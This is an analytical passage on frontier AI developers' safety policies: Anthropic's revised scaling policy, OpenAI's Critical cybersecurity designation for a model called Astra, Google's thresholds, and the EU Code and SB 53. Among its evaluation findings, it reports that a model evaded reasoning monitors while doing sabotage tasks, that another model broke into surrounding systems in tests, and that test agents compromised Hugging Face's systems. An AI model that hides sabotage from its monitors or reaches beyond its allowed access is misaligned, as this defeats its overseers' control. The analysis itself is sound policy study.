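A simple calculation shows why the comparison with rivals is both reasonable and dangerous. Suppose five developers offer equally capable models, and an attacker has an independent 20% chance of getting past each one's safeguards. With four models available, the attacker gets past at least one 59% of the time:

1 − 0.8⁴ = 0.59.

If five developers each offer a model that carries an independent 20% risk of harm, the public faces a combined risk of 67%. Each developer can truthfully say that its model adds only eight percentage points to the risk from the other four. It can also use these figures to justify refusing to stop alone, because its withdrawal would only lower the risk to 59%. The first developer to offer such a model can't use this defence, because its model adds the full 20 points.

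### Why Anthropic gave up its fixed rule

An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* was much closer to a veto. It allowed the company to deploy a model if the model's abilities were far enough below the thresholds, or if the model had passed one and the ASL-3 safeguards were in place. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Such promises were common. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared 12 developers' policies and found conditions for halting development in eight.

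On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced that commitment. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes this as a shift from a "binary trigger" to more flexible responses. Anthropic's main reason was that a company that pauses alone may leave the field to developers with weaker protections and lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic also says that lists of required controls for future models had proved too rigid, so the policy now specifies what a developer should be able to argue instead of which controls it should have.

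Anthropic's policy still includes two promises to delay, but both depend on its competitors. The first applies if Anthropic has or will soon have a model that crosses the automated-research threshold, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Under the second, if all competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise applies in the most likely difficult case, where several companies have similarly capable models and at least one has poor safeguards. Anthropic says it would still "strongly consider" pausing in such cases.

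Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that Anthropic had abandoned commitments, including one not to proceed when doing so would be dangerous. In a second post of the same name, he added that other people had relied on those promises when making important decisions. This objection applies even if the new policy is better, because a rule gives outsiders little assurance if its author can rewrite it when it becomes hard to follow.

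Critics of the other two policies raise similar points. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis of the 2025 version, finds almost nothing in it about how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work, and notes that OpenAI hadn't yet decided how to respond at the Critical level. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the latest revision overall but criticises its thin section on governance and its reliance on internal judgement. Google acknowledges that its assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis" and says mitigations should be judged holistically, "balancing safety with innovation".

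### Acting before the evidence is complete

Developers have often applied safeguards because they couldn't show that a model was below a threshold. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It had ruled out earlier models having crossed the threshold for chemical and biological weapons. It could not rule this out for Opus 4, though it had not established that the model had crossed the threshold. Eight days earlier, Anthropic had narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, reasoning that the relevant dangers didn't warrant it.

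In June 2025, OpenAI announced stronger biology safeguards as its models approached the High capability level. In July, it treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. It first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026.

The clearest case is GPT-6 Astra, the first model OpenAI designated Critical. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out Critical ability in cybersecurity. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements, and extended its monitoring to all uses of the model as an agent.

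The designation followed on 1 September. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Some of those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, so OpenAI built another test from 20 more recent ones. Astra did much better on it than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a hardened browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to go from an ordinary user account to full control.

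Two days later, OpenAI released the model. It had concluded that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The evidence for this was mixed:

- Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for Sol. Classifiers and account monitoring have to catch what gets through.
- In tests that tempted models to break into surrounding systems instead of solving a hard task, Sol tried to do so 56% of the time and Astra never did.
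- Monitoring became less reliable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra, when instructed to evade monitors that read its reasoning, could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks undetected.

The threshold changed what OpenAI did. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. OpenAI also limited Astra's most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers at first. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged this would also delay some legitimate defensive work.

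The threshold caused only part of the delay. OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks after agents taking a cybersecurity test compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved in the incident. Before it, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on work that combined advanced abilities with access to tools, sensitive systems and networks. Afterwards, it extended monitoring to all training and testing with tools for models at least as capable as Sol. OpenAI also concluded that it needed to go beyond its existing framework, which fits the criticism that it had not worked out in advance how to respond to Critical abilities.

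To account for uncertainty, Google sets an "alert threshold" below each Critical Capability Level to warn it that a model might reach the level before the next full assessment. When a model triggers the alert, experts analyse how close it is and prepare a response. Google may respond by raising the alert threshold if it judges that the model is still far from the capability level. This avoids unnecessary restrictions, but it also lets the company change its own warning threshold.

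In April 2026 Google added Tracked Capability Levels to its framework to cover risks that are significant but not severe. Google DeepMind (2025) had described the previous version as designed to address risks in proportion to their severity. The level for stealth and situational awareness applies if Google can't rule out that a model would significantly undermine human control, which puts the burden of proof on showing that the model is safe. But Google then only has to assess the model periodically, and it adds further safeguards only if it finds the remaining risk unacceptable.

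### The automated-research threshold in 2026

It can be hard to tell whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, as Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows. In February 2026, the company determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the version then in force. But Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that ruling out the threshold was becoming difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage despite that determination, as it had promised to do for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

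METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low.

Anthropic also changed the definition. In April it clarified that the threshold meant double the rate of AI progress, not double the productivity of researchers. In July it excluded cases in which AI tools made progress much faster than it would have been without them, but the overall rate was constant or slowing. It explained that the threshold is supposed to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement and "has proven difficult to operationalize".

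The next assessment, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), was published in August and covered models up to 15 July, a week after that revision. It devotes a section to the updated threshold and, according to Zinner (2026) in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, puts the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, which had access to a fuller private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. With the ninefold baseline from Anthropic's example, that would mean a yearly gain of about 76 times, compared with 81 at the threshold. The difference in risk between those rates is too small to justify treating them very differently, and the measurements are hardly precise enough to tell them apart.

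METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. It found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold, though most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), published the same day, reported METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers attributed much of the acceleration to help from AI.

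Five days later, Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. The day before, it had published an assessment of its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which concluded with some uncertainty that this model had not met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the policy counts expected as well as observed acceleration. Zinner justifies counting expected acceleration by pointing out that the research behind a faster trend is already finished by the time test results show it, so a company that waited for proof would always apply its safeguards late.

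A forecast is also harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic's redactions kept METR from publishing forecasts for future models, and the filing doesn't identify the models, the expected acceleration or the date. Some of what the determination requires is also undecided. Under the policy, Anthropic plans to log critical AI development comprehensively, pursue ambitious security projects and test alignment systematically. The policy requires outside review when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses this threshold. Anthropic has not said that any current model crosses it, and was still evaluating the implications in November.

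In August, Mowshowitz predicted in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that if a leading developer's model technically crossed a threshold in an apparently harmless way, the developer would change the threshold or find another way to ignore the event. The April and July revisions lend this some support. The November determination counts against it, since Anthropic could have waited for clearer measurements. Mowshowitz also expects developers to act if a model is obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold. Together, these responses would make a threshold's exact wording matter less.

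### What the EU Code and SB 53 require

GovAI observes that voluntary policies like these became a basis for regulations including California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act. Neither law sets a specific capability level at which a developer must stop.

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the developer defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it applies mitigations based on the results. The law lets each developer set its own thresholds, but it defines catastrophic risk partly by scale, as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" more loosely in its own policy, so it addresses the legal definition in a separate document.

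The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. For each systemic risk they identify, signatories define measurable tiers based on a model's capabilities, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. They may add other measures, such as the model's tendency to behave in a certain way, or use different criteria if tiers don't suit the risk. They must leave a safety margin and may go ahead with a model only if they judge each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable. A good result for one risk therefore can't offset an unacceptable result for another. The developer still decides what is acceptable, subject to supervision by the EU's AI Office.

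### How far the comparison with access rules goes

The policies support the general idea behind a combination rule. Three competing companies independently concluded that they shouldn't average a dangerous ability with harmless ones. In most cases, crossing a threshold leads to closer judgement, as in the two-stage design for agents. A model above the threshold can still be released to the public if its safeguards are convincing, much as Meta's rule lets an agent with all three properties run under supervision.

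The comparison is weaker for evidence. An assessor can read most of an agent's access from its configuration, though researchers have repeatedly found outlets that assessors missed. But a model's ability has to be estimated from tests. A success can settle the question, as when Astra built a working attack on a hardened browser, but a failure may only mean that the testers gave the model the wrong tools or too little time, so developers often write that they "cannot rule out" an ability. Tests can also become too easy to be informative. The security blogger notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had reached their ceiling by August.

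Access is also much easier to remove than knowledge. An owner can disconnect the tool an agent uses to send data, but OpenAI couldn't remove Astra's knowledge of software flaws in the same way. It could train the model to refuse, block suspicious requests and limit who may use certain functions, but supporters of the trifecta rule distrust these kinds of defence. Anyone who stole the weights could remove such safeguards and keep the ability, which is why Google and Anthropic tie their thresholds to security against theft.

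Developers' strongest reason for relaxing their rules is that a rival's poorly protected model may make their own release less significant, because an attacker can use either. An agent's owner can't use this reason to relax the trifecta rule, because another company's poorly protected inbox assistant doesn't make the owner's password resets any safer.

An agent needs both ability and access to cause harm. OpenAI's summary of the Critical level describes what Astra can do "with the right tools and access", and the test results the company published come from a version with special access to cybersecurity functions, not from the standard product. An assessor therefore can't determine from a developer's finding about a model's ability whether a particular agent is safe to connect to a mailbox.
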